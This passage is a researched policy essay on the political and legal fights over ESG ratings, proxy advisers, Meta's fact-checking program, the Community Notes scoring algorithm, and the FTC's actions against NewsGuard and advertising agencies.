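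S&P followed its published rules when it dropped Tesla from its ESG index, and each step was defensible. The removal still looked absurd to anyone who thought an ESG index was about climate change, and it gave opponents an example they could explain in one sentence. S&P put Tesla back a year later.

Utah's leaders had meanwhile complained about a different S&P product. The company's credit rating business had begun publishing scores from 1 to 5 for how much ESG factors affected the creditworthiness of borrowers, including the states. That September Missouri's attorney general announced an investigation into whether S&P's ESG work broke consumer protection law, and other Republican attorneys general joined. In August 2023 S&P stopped publishing the scores in its credit reports, saying that written explanations worked better. It gave no political reason, but the timing suggests one. S&P gave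 up little, since it did not change how ESG factors enter its ratings and its analysts could still consider droughts and lawsuits.

Missouri had also opened an investigation of Morningstar and its ESG rater, Sustainalytics, in August 2022, partly over alleged bias against Israel. The bias complaint had some substance, since a law firm hired by Morningstar had already reported problems in one human rights product, though it found no systemic bias. Morningstar discontinued the product.

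### Texas SB 13

Texas targeted the users of ESG criteria. Its SB 13, which took effect in September 2021, bars state entities from investing in or contracting with companies that "boycott" energy companies. According to The Race to the Bottom's *Texas Anti-ESG Law Falls, Financial Markets Hang in the Balance*, the Texas Senate saw ESG practices as a threat to the state's energy sector. In August 2022 the state comptroller blacklisted BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and nine European banks and asset managers.

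In 2025, after BlackRock left two climate alliances for investors, Texas removed it from a list of financial firms that it said boycotted energy companies. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes the firm's long effort to regain favor, including a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in the electrical trades. But in November 2025, New York City's Democratic comptroller recommended that city pension funds drop BlackRock on the grounds that its climate plans were too weak.

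The American Sustainable Business Council, a group of businesses that favor sustainability, challenged SB 13 in court. *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law* (Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, 2026) reports that Judge Alan Albright found the law unconstitutional on February 4, 2026, because it was too vague and restricted too much speech. Part of the problem was the law's definition of a boycott, which, as the law firm Freshfields explains, covered "any action" intended to penalize a fossil fuel company or limit commercial relations with it. A firm might therefore be punished for urging others not to invest.

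On May 29, in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, let the state enforce SB 13 during its appeal. Judge James Ho, the only judge to give reasons, wrote that SB 13 "is about spending, not speech", and compared it to state laws against contractors that boycott Israel, which another appeals court had upheld. Governments have wide freedom to choose whom they hire, but the comparison is more convincing for a bank that refuses to lend to oil companies than for one that merely criticizes them.

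Two judges appointed by Democrats joined Ho in granting the order, though not in the opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026), so the order had no obvious partisan split. The attorney general's office said on June 3 that it would resume enforcement, according to *Fifth Circuit Grants Stay of Injunction Blocking the Anti-ESG “Boycott Law”* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The order did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and in November the Climate Litigation Database's page on *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* still listed no decision on the merits.

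The appeal may never be decided. *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Democrats won every statewide office in Texas on November 3. The defendants are the attorney general and the comptroller, and their successors could drop the appeal. Albright's ruling would then stand, unless someone else got permission to defend the law.

### What the boycott cost Texas borrowers

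Texas cities and school districts borrow by selling bonds through banks. SB 13 took effect together with SB 19, a similar law protecting the gun industry, and five of the largest bond underwriters left the Texas market. Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov's *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (2022) uses the underwriters' departure to estimate what the laws cost.

Garrett and Ivanov compared Texas borrowers that had relied on the departing banks with Texas borrowers that had not, before and after the laws took effect. Anything else that raised interest rates across the state should have affected both groups. Borrowing costs rose more for borrowers that had relied on those banks, and fewer banks bid for bonds sold at auction. Garrett and Ivanov estimated that Texas borrowers would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on the $32 billion they borrowed in the first eight months, or about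 1 to 1.7% of the amount borrowed.

People often cite these figures as the cost of SB 13, but the study cannot separate that law's effect from the effect of the gun law, which was the main problem for some of the banks. The comparison also assumes that costs for the two groups would otherwise have moved together. The biggest dispute is over how long the effect lasted. Defenders of the laws said other banks would fill the gap, and some of the original five did come back, so extending the first eight months' cost over many years would probably overstate the total. A study funded by climate advocates applied the Texas results to six other states, where no comparable group of banks had left, which makes it much weaker evidence than the original paper.

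### The campaign against proxy advisers

Corporate executives disliked proxy advisers long before ESG became a partisan issue, largely because the advisers sometimes recommend votes against executives' pay or their preferred directors. In 2020 the SEC, under a chairman appointed by President Trump, adopted rules that business groups had sought, including one requiring advisers to share their recommendations with the companies concerned. The SEC's Democratic majority reversed much of this in 2022. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the SEC could not regulate the advice under its rules on soliciting shareholder votes, which removed the legal basis for the 2020 rules.

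Texas had by then passed its own law, SB 2337. It required proxy advisers that considered "nonfinancial" factors to tell their clients and the company, and to announce on their websites, that the advice was not solely in shareholders' financial interest. According to the Climate Litigation Database's page on *Glass, Lewis & Co. v. Paxton*, the law counted ESG factors as nonfinancial, although whether they are is what the two sides dispute. An adviser who warned that a refinery's flood risk would cost shareholders money might have had to tell them that the warning was not solely in their financial interest.

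ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing among other things that Texas was forcing them to publish the government's opinion of their work. Judge Albright, who later ruled on SB 13, blocked enforcement in August 2025, three days before the law was due to take effect. His order protects only ISS and Glass Lewis, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of New Texas Proxy Advisor Law* (2025). Texas dropped its appeal that November. A Kansas law that burdened recommendations against management's wishes would have helped executives whatever their politics, but a federal judge there blocked it in June 2026, according to Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*.

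States have also sued the advisers under older laws against deceiving consumers. Florida sued first, in November 2025, and Iowa, Nebraska, Texas and West Virginia each sued ISS on May 20, 2026. Texas then sued Glass Lewis on July 29. Ballotpedia's *Texas sues Glass Lewis over proxy advice disclosures* (2026) reports that Texas accuses the firm of advertising its advice as objective while weighing ESG factors.

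These suits avoid the main defect of SB 2337, because a state may punish false advertising without disfavoring any opinion. No court had ruled on the allegations by mid-August 2026. Texas's incoming Democratic attorney general will inherit both Texas cases and could drop them. The new attorney general could also use the consumer protection law behind them against companies that exaggerate how green they are.

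In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department and the Labor Department to examine proxy advisers. The FTC had reportedly opened an antitrust investigation a month earlier.

In August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter telling ISS that it had no plans to challenge the business, on the understanding that ISS would advise only on voting and governance. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026), the department did so because ISS now sells consulting to corporations and because ISS and Glass Lewis together control more than 90% of the industry. Both complaints are fair. A firm that advises shareholders on how to vote at a company's meeting should not also want that company as a customer, and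 this would be true even if ISS had never mentioned climate change. The department did not accuse ISS of breaking the law.

The SEC's investigation worries ISS most, because the agency wants to know how individual clients voted. The investigation began in March 2026, and in September the SEC asked a federal court to enforce a subpoena for four years of records. *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes the agency as saying it may ask whether ISS's advice is "driven by a particular political or policy aim" at clients' expense. ISS replied that handing over the data would expose it and its clients to retaliation.

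Both positions are reasonable. ISS must act in its clients' interests, and the SEC can hardly check whether it does without knowing something about what the clients wanted. But the data would also identify investors that had voted for climate proposals, and the administration had announced its hostility to such votes before the investigation began. An order letting a small group of examiners see but not share the records might meet both concerns. At a hearing in late October, the judge seemed reluctant to block the subpoena, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*.

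### What the advisers gave up

ISS had changed its advice before most of the lawsuits. In February 2025 it stopped considering race and gender when recommending votes on directors of American companies. For 2026 it also ended its general support for several kinds of environmental and social proposals, and now judges them case by case.

Glass Lewis went further, announcing in October 2025 that in 2027 it would replace its single house voting policy with a choice of perspectives for clients. This is a sensible answer to the charge that advisers impose their own values, but a small pension fund may not have the staff to choose carefully and may simply take the first option listed.

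Some customers have left. JPMorgan's asset management business said in January 2026 that it would stop using outside proxy advisers for votes at American companies. But Glass Lewis has stayed in the ESG business. In September 2026 it merged with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company, to expand in Europe (Dina 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*).

The court victories did not prevent any of this, because a judge who stops a state from enforcing a law cannot refund the cost of fighting several governments at once or make nervous customers stay.

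### Values presented as financial measurement

The critics' best argument, even for someone who cares a lot about climate change, is that ESG ratings should not give financial forecasts and moral judgments the same label. A low score for a company's climate policy could be a forecast that the company will lose money or a judgment that it is doing harm. Either may be worth buying, but an investor who pays for the forecast should not receive the judgment instead. Texas makes this point in its lawsuit when it criticizes ISS for calling its advice "independent and objective", according to The Texas Lawbook.

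Raters and advisers reply that the financial risks are real, because floods damage factories, governments tax carbon, and mistreated workers sue. They add that their clients are professionals who can read the published methods and can buy voting advice that follows their own instructions. They also say that their assessments are opinions protected by the First Amendment.

The reply is strong where nobody misled the clients, but weaker for ordinary savers, who didn't choose the adviser and will probably never read its methods. Its strength also depends on the criterion. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find a real relationship between ESG scores and stock returns once they allow for the noise in any single rater's scores. This gives the raters some support, although returns could also have risen because ESG funds were buying the same stocks. The evidence on diversity is weaker. The best-known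 studies linking diverse executive teams to higher profits came from the consulting firm McKinsey, and other researchers could not reproduce the result for large American companies.

Some of the attorneys general claim much more than this. Ken Paxton, who brought the Texas suits, accused ISS of trying to "smuggle radical, liberal ideology" into companies. The Nebraska Attorney General cites an unfavorable recommendation on Warren Buffett's seat on Berkshire Hathaway's board as proof of how far ISS had strayed. Shareholders can reasonably want more information from a company even when its director has a superb record as an investor, as Buffett does. The example would be better evidence of deception if clients had thought climate played no part in the advice.

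### Complaints from the left

Critics on the left say that ESG ratings make polluters look respectable. In 2021 Bloomberg Businessweek examined 155 American companies whose ratings MSCI had raised and found only one for which a cut in emissions was among the reasons. MSCI decided that climate change posed no significant risk to McDonald's profits, so it stopped counting the company's carbon emissions and then raised its rating.

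This is nearly the reverse of the complaint from Texas. MSCI had left out a factor that did not affect profits, as conservatives say a rater should, and environmentalists found the resulting rating worthless. Both groups can fairly complain that the name is misleading, but they want incompatible changes to the method, so no single score could satisfy both.

Tariq Fancy, a former head of sustainable investing at BlackRock, makes a different objection, that ESG investing distracts the public from measures that would work, such as a carbon tax. This would be a serious problem if buying ESG funds made people less willing to support such laws, but it is hard to know how often that happens.

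### The European Union's approach

The European Union adopted a regulation on ESG ratings in November 2024, and it has applied since July 2, 2026. Raters that operate in the EU need authorization from the European Securities and Markets Authority. They must keep their ratings separate from services such as consulting, explain their methods and data, and disclose whether a rating covers risks to the company, its effects on the world, or both. If they combine environmental, social and governance scores, they must give the weights. The regulation also forbids public authorities from interfering with the content or methods of ratings.

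Raters will therefore continue to disagree. Berg and colleagues prefer this to standardizing ESG ratings, which they think would lock in an imperfect measure, help companies manipulate it, and discourage research into better ones.

The EU regulation and Texas's SB 2337 both rely on disclosure, but Texas required a warning only from advisers who considered factors its legislators distrusted. The EU requires the same information from every ESG rater, including one that gives oil companies high scores. The EU rules would help an investor notice that McDonald's emissions had no effect on its rating, but would not require MSCI to count them. Raters already in business had until November 2026 to apply for authorization, so it is too early to know how strictly the EU will enforce the rules on conflicts of interest.

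## Fact-checkers and news raters

ESG ratings are hard to prove wrong because no single event shows what score a company deserved. Fact-checkers' verdicts should be easier to defend, since they concern whether a statement is true, but fact-checkers have still lost a lot of influence. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has been fighting the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has put all the largest advertising agencies under orders that discourage them from using ratings like NewsGuard's.

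### Meta's fact-checking program

Facebook started its fact-checking program in December 2016, after critics blamed it for spreading false stories during that year's presidential election. To take part, an organization needed certification from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism school, had set up a year earlier. European fact-checkers can now use a regional network instead, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. The IFCN requires its members to be nonpartisan, to disclose their funding, sources and methods, and to correct mistakes openly. Poynter has also owned PolitiFact, one of the American partners, since 2018, so the IFCN and one of the organizations it certified had the same owner. Nobody has shown that this affected a review, but it is an avoidable conflict of interest.

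Meta paid its fact-checking partners under contract and became a major source of income for many of them. It had 10 in the United States, including USA Today, PolitiFact and the news agency AFP, according to *How Meta's fact-checking programme works*, a guide written by AFP and published by The Guardian Nigeria.

A typical check went like this:

1. Meta's software and users' complaints flagged suspicious posts, and partners could also find their own.
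2. A partner chose what to check. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* asks partners to concentrate on provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential, and to leave opinion and satire alone. Meta also exempted politicians' own posts and advertisements.
3. The partner researched the claim, published an article about it and gave the post a rating.
4. Meta attached a label linking to the article. It also showed the post to fewer people if the rating was "false", "altered" or "partly false". A post rated "missing context" usually got only the label, as Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* explains.
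5. Meta's software looked for near-identical posts and treated them the same way.

The person who posted the claim could correct it or appeal the rating, according to PolitiFact. Accounts that repeatedly shared false claims could face penalties.

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) reported that a "false" rating reduced future views by more than 80% on average. The fact-checkers judged whether a claim was false, but Meta alone decided the penalty for posting it.

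### Why Meta ended it in the United States

Meta announced the change on January 7, 2025. According to PBS, the company said that the experts had their own biases and that too much content ended up being checked. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the fact-checkers "too politically biased".

Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, was due to take office less than two weeks later. When a reporter asked Trump that day whether Meta was responding to the threats, he answered "probably". In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) calls the decision a "sop to the Trump administration". Mantzarlis, the IFCN's first director, is not a neutral observer, but the timing supports his view. Zuckerberg may also have believed what he said about bias.

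The fact-checkers replied that they had never censored anyone. According to a statement published by Poynter (2025), Meta had set the program's scope from the start and "always held the cards". It is true that Meta was the one that reduced the reach of posts, but the reply is somewhat evasive, because the fact-checkers knew what Meta would do with a "false" rating and took Meta's money to supply ratings. Still, if too much content was being checked or the penalties were too harsh, Meta could have changed its own rules without ending the program.

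The fact-checkers did make mistakes that critics could use against them. In 2020 PolitiFact gave its harshest rating to a claim that scientists had made the COVID-19 virus in a laboratory, then withdrew the rating in 2021 because the question was still open. Also in 2021, another of Facebook's fact-checking partners had the platform label an article in the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, about poor practices at a contractor in Pfizer's vaccine trial. The *BMJ* said the fact-check had found no factual error in its article. In both cases the fact-checkers treated a disputed or merely unwelcome claim as if it were false. Fact-checkers also have a lot of discretion over what to check, and one who rated every claim correctly could still be unfair by mostly choosing claims from one party.

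Meta's fact-checking program continues outside the United States for now. Meta lists more than 90 partner organizations working in more than 60 languages, and its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* still provides for reduced distribution abroad. On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing the program's replacement, Community Notes, in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) describes the test as a step toward replacing professional fact-checkers there too. Three days later, The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that the board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, wants Meta to keep both fact-checking and Community Notes.

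### Whether unequal penalties show bias

Conservatives had long said that platforms punished them more often than they punished liberals, which was true at least on Twitter. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024), Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues asked whether the difference showed that the judges were biased.

Researchers selected 9,000 Twitter users who had been politically active in October 2020, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

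To test whether "low-quality" just meant whatever liberal fact-checkers dislike, Mosleh and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings by politically balanced groups of laypeople, and again with ratings by Republican laypeople only. The gap remained both times. They found a similar pattern in seven other datasets covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023. A platform that suspended people for sharing low-quality links, without knowing their politics, would still have suspended more conservatives than liberals.

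The Republican-only ratings are the most persuasive part of the study because liberal bias can't explain them. But the study used ratings of whole sites, not individual posts, and laypeople tend to distrust sites they have never heard of. It shows that bias can't be inferred from the totals alone, but it doesn't prove that Twitter was fair. Twitter could have been biased in addition to facing a real difference in behavior, and separating the two would require looking at how it treated similar posts from each side.

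A platform could also avoid relying on experts for the ratings. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (*Science Advances*, 2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues took 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, and 1,128 ordinary Americans each rated about 20 after reading only the headline and first sentence.

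The three professionals' ratings had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.62, and all three reached the same verdict on only about half the articles. Average ratings from balanced groups of Democrats and Republicans, with as few as a dozen or two people, matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched each other.

A small balanced panel can produce nearly the same answers as experts, much more cheaply, and its answers are harder to dismiss as one party's opinion. Some people hope that similar panels could help set criteria for AI. But Allen and colleagues chose who rated what, and the participants had nothing to gain by lying. On a real platform, volunteers choose which posts to judge, and many take part because they want their side to win.

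### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes uses partisan volunteers to try to reach judgments that both sides can accept. Twitter, now X, began testing it in 2021 as Birdwatch and later published the algorithm, which Meta used as the starting point for its own version.

A contributor writes a short note under a misleading post, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Software then looks at all the ratings and tries to explain each of them with a simple model:

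*predicted rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)*

The terms mean the following:

- μ is a baseline, roughly how generous ratings are overall.
- i(user) is how generous this particular rater is. Someone who calls everything helpful gets a high value, so their praise counts for less.
- f(user) and f(note) are viewpoint terms. If both are positive or both are negative, their product is positive, and the model expects the user to like the note. If the signs differ, it expects the user to dislike it.
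- i(note) is whatever approval remains after the other terms have done their work. This is the note's score.

The software starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until its predictions are close to the real ratings. People who tend to rate alike end up with similar viewpoint terms, and in American data the result looks a lot like left and right, even though nobody tells the software who is a Democrat or a Republican. The software also penalizes large values, and in X's published settings the penalty on the i terms is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoint terms. So when one side's support can explain a note's popularity, the model uses the viewpoint terms to account for it instead of giving the note a high score. In X's main model, a note needs a score of about 0.40 to appear publicly.

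Suppose ten people rate two notes. Eight lean left and have a viewpoint term of −1, and two lean right and have a viewpoint term of +1. The baseline is 0.3, all ten are equally generous, and we ignore the penalties.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
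| Note's viewpoint term | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Note's score | 0.2 | 0.575 |
| Shown at a threshold of 0.40 | No | Yes |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a right-leaning one. For Note B, it predicts 0.75 and 1. These predictions match the share of each group that found each note helpful. The penalties would lower both scores somewhat, but Note B would still pass.

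A simple vote would treat the notes equally, since each has 80% approval. The model in effect averages the ratings by side instead of by person, so the left's four-to-one majority among the ten people gives it no advantage. A group can't push through a partisan note just by recruiting more like-minded members.

But the score measures agreement between people who usually disagree, not whether a note is true. If Note A accurately corrected a false claim that the right likes, it would still stay hidden for as long as right-leaning raters rejected it.

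### Accuracy, delay and the share of notes shown

The notes that do appear are mostly accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, researchers checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X and found about 97% entirely accurate. That is impressive for anonymous volunteers, but the study covered only one subject and only notes that had already passed the test.

About 10% of the notes that contributors write on X are published, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Meta's early share was lower. As of September 2025, it had published 6% of the 15,000 notes its contributors had written, according to figures in *Meta expands Community Notes with user alerts* (Çıtak, 2025). Some of the unpublished notes were surely bad, but Mündges, who works for a network of European fact-checkers, argues that many were accurate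 and that the need for consensus gives each side a veto over corrections it doesn't like.

Notes also arrive late. In a submission to Meta's Oversight Board, LatamChequea (2025), a coalition of Latin American fact-checkers, put the average delay on X at 14 days. A few notes on very old posts could raise that average a lot, so the typical note probably appears sooner. But even a day is a long delay for a viral post. A 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared on X, but by only about 12% over the whole life of the post, because most of the sharing had already happened.

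To measure how many false posts get a note, Mantzarlis looked for notes on posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. He found them on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York City's mayoral election. Meta told Mantzarlis that it now puts notes on twice as many posts a day as it labeled under the American fact-checking program, and that its system needs time to mature.

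Both could be right. AFP chose those posts because professionals thought they mattered, and volunteers may be correcting other things. That would still be a problem if the other things are less important. The IFCN's director worries that the most polarizing claims go without notes, as one would expect from a system that needs both sides to agree.

Meta's other figures are hard to interpret. In September 2026 it said that 1.4 million contributors had written more than 50,000 notes in the United States, and that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July. Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. Most of the gap arises because Meta's software applies a fact-checker's label to every matching post it finds, while each copy of a post needs its own note and ratings. The European figure is therefore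 a poor measure of how many claims were checked, but it does show how many posts with false claims now go unlabeled in a system without automatic matching.

A note on Meta's platforms does not affect how widely a post spreads, so Meta dropped both the professional fact-checkers and the penalty of reduced reach. The censorship complaint was mainly about the penalty, which Meta could have ended while keeping the fact-checkers' labels.

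Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Mündges, who cites reporting by Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for. AI contributors could reduce delays and widen coverage, since software can write a note in seconds. The notes still need approval from raters who tend to disagree with each other, which limits the damage a biased AI writer could do.

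During the Latin American test, contributors can sign up but the public will see no notes, and professional fact-checking will continue. Meta has promised to assess each country separately. It has not said what share of notes, what delay or what coverage would be good enough, so outsiders will find it difficult to say that the test failed.

### NewsGuard's ratings

NewsGuard rates whole news sites instead of single claims. Veteran journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, founded it in 2018. Its analysts score a site on nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Each criterion is worth a published number of points, for a total of 100. Sites can comment before publication, and each rating comes with a "Nutrition Label" with the evidence. Consumers can subscribe,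 but advertisers matter more here. An average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), too many for any advertiser to check.

Published criteria let people dispute a rating, and NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have changed their practices after dealing with it. The ratings still depend on judgment. An analyst must decide how many false stories count as "repeatedly", and NewsGuard must decide how many points honesty about ownership is worth compared with accuracy. A site with a low score can lose advertising on all its articles, including the good ones.

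Conservatives say that NewsGuard marks their outlets down. NewsGuard answers that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and that the conservative Daily Caller scores higher than the liberal Daily Kos. Neither argument is strong evidence, because NewsGuard chose which pairs to compare, and a lower average for conservative sites would not show bias, for the reason Mosleh and colleagues gave. Critics would have a stronger case if they found sites with similar records but different scores.

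Both left-leaning and conservative outlets have complained about NewsGuard. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued it for defamation in 2023 and lost. But the campaign that reached the government came mainly from Newsmax, a conservative network rated lower than several conservative outlets it competes with for advertising. Newsmax therefore had a commercial motive as well as a political one.

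### The FCC, the FTC and the advertising agencies

In November 2024, days after Trump's election, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. He described NewsGuard as part of a "censorship cartel" that the new administration must dismantle. That same month, Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts that might violate antitrust law. Trump made both men chairmen of their agencies.

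Ferguson said in April 2025 that regulators can investigate and "cost you a lot of money", so the easiest course for a company is to do as they say. On May 20 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It covered essentially every document since the company's founding, including reporters' notes and the names of all its customers. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages and says its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from advertising clients.

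At the same time, the FTC was reviewing a merger between Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the largest advertising agencies. In June 2025 it proposed to approve the merger if the new company agreed not to steer advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax objected that this would still allow Omnicom to use NewsGuard, which claims to rate journalism, not politics. The final order, issued in September, also barred the company from steering advertising based on opinions about whether news reports are true or whether a publisher follows journalistic standards. The FTC said it made the change in response to public comments. NewsGuard says the only comments asking for it came from Newsmax and groups Newsmax funds.

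The change in wording is the best evidence against the FTC. The earlier ban on political discrimination was at least arguably neutral, but the final version forbids using accuracy itself as a reason for choosing where to advertise. The FTC adopted it after a company with a poor rating complained that the neutral version would not work against the rater.

The FTC has a better argument about collusion. It alleges that the big agencies agreed on common "brand safety" standards, the rules for keeping advertisements away from content that might embarrass the advertiser. According to MediaPost, the FTC says the agencies did this through their trade associations and made sites with supposed misinformation ineligible for advertising. Antitrust law is normally concerned with competitors that jointly decide whom to do business with, whatever the politics of those they exclude. If every large agency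 applies the same standard, an advertiser who disagrees with it cannot switch to a large agency with a different one. But this argument against agreements between agencies does not explain why a single agency should be unable to consult a rater on its own. NewsGuard also says that it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand safety tools.

NewsGuard asked the FTC to withdraw the demand in January 2026 and sued the following month, represented by FIRE, the free speech group that also took part in the accreditation debate. The FTC rejected the request and denied that the investigation was retaliation. It dropped the demand in April, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. Three more ad agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had accepted conditions like Omnicom's, and the FTC told the court that this had resolved its concerns about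 NewsGuard.

The forbidden grounds in the FTC's Dentsu order include any view about contested facts, "such as their characterization as 'misinformation'", and journalistic standards set by a third party. An ad agency may still apply such standards if an advertiser explicitly asks, so NewsGuard goes a little too far when it calls the Omnicom condition a blacklist. However, few advertisers will know to ask, and the agency can no longer routinely recommend the standards.

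Havas settled in mid-2026, which put all the "Big Six" agencies under similar orders. The FTC approved that case by a vote of one to zero, with its other commissioner recused. Congress designed the commission to have five members from both parties.

### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so Meta was free to drop its fact-checkers, and an advertiser can drop NewsGuard for any reason or none.

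Raters have strong protection against the government. The judge who dismissed Consortium News's suit treated NewsGuard's ratings as protected editorial opinion, similar to a newspaper's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the government may not interfere with private speech to correct what it sees as a bias. NewsGuard therefore doesn't have to prove that its ratings are fair, and even if Ferguson is right that they favor the left, that gives him no power to correct them. The protection does not cover fraud or illegal agreements between competitors. The fraud exception is why the states suing proxy advisers accuse them of deceiving their clients.

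The government put pressure on companies that might buy NewsGuard's ratings rather than ordering NewsGuard to change one. The leading case on this kind of pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the partisan roles were reversed.

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services under a Democratic governor. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida high school in 2018, she urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA) and similar groups. According to the NRA, she also met with executives of the insurer Lloyd's and told them she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's and two other firms later agreed to stop providing some or all insurance programs for the NRA. Some of those programs were illegal under New York law.

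The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA. Officials may criticize a group as harshly as they like and may enforce the law against the companies it deals with, but they may not threaten those companies in order to punish the group's speech. To tell persuasion from a threat, the justices looked at the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The fact that some of the insurance was illegal did not excuse Vullo, if she had used her enforcement power to attack the NRA's views. (The Court had to assume that the NRA's account was true, since there had been no trial.)

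Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* describes a hearing at which NewsGuard's lawyer relied on *Vullo*. NewsGuard's case closely resembles *Vullo*, with the advertising agencies in the position of the insurers. The FTC had power over the agencies' merger and their antitrust liability, and Ferguson had spelled out the consequences. The FTC can reply that it was investigating real collusion among the agencies, though Vullo also had real violations to point to. A court would have to weigh that reply against Ferguson's statements about NewsGuard.

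### Why a winner can still lose its customers

Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, had already had early success in a similar case. It had reported that X placed major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts, and it received an FTC demand on the same day as NewsGuard. A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025 as probable retaliation, and the D.C. Circuit left that order in place during the appeal in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The vote was two to one, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. By then Media Matters had cut its staff, and *The New York Times* had reported that the group had spent about $15 million on legal fees fighting Elon Musk and several governments and had considered closing.

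NewsGuard has done less well so far. In April 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to temporarily block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the costs of the investigation were themselves restricting its speech, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on October 6, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges also questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about harm. The appeal was apparently still undecided in early December.

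Harm of this kind is difficult to prove because customers rarely explain why they leave. One long-time client told NewsGuard that "recent developments" called for a more cautious approach, and did not renew. Other companies may decide against becoming customers without ever contacting NewsGuard. The FTC's demand for customers' names probably added to the harm, even though the agency eventually dropped it, because a company that buys ratings to avoid controversy will not want a federal agency to see its name on a customer list.

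The agencies also had little reason to fight the FTC, whether or not they thought it was right. NewsGuard's ratings were a small part of what they offered, and settling let Omnicom complete a merger and the others end an antitrust case. NewsGuard's lawsuit challenges the Omnicom condition, but Dentsu, WPP, Publicis and Havas accepted their orders in separate cases. Even if NewsGuard wins, those four may still be unwilling to use its ratings.

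The NRA's victory did not bring much relief either. In July 2025, seven years after the insurers left, a lower court ruled that Vullo could not be made to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

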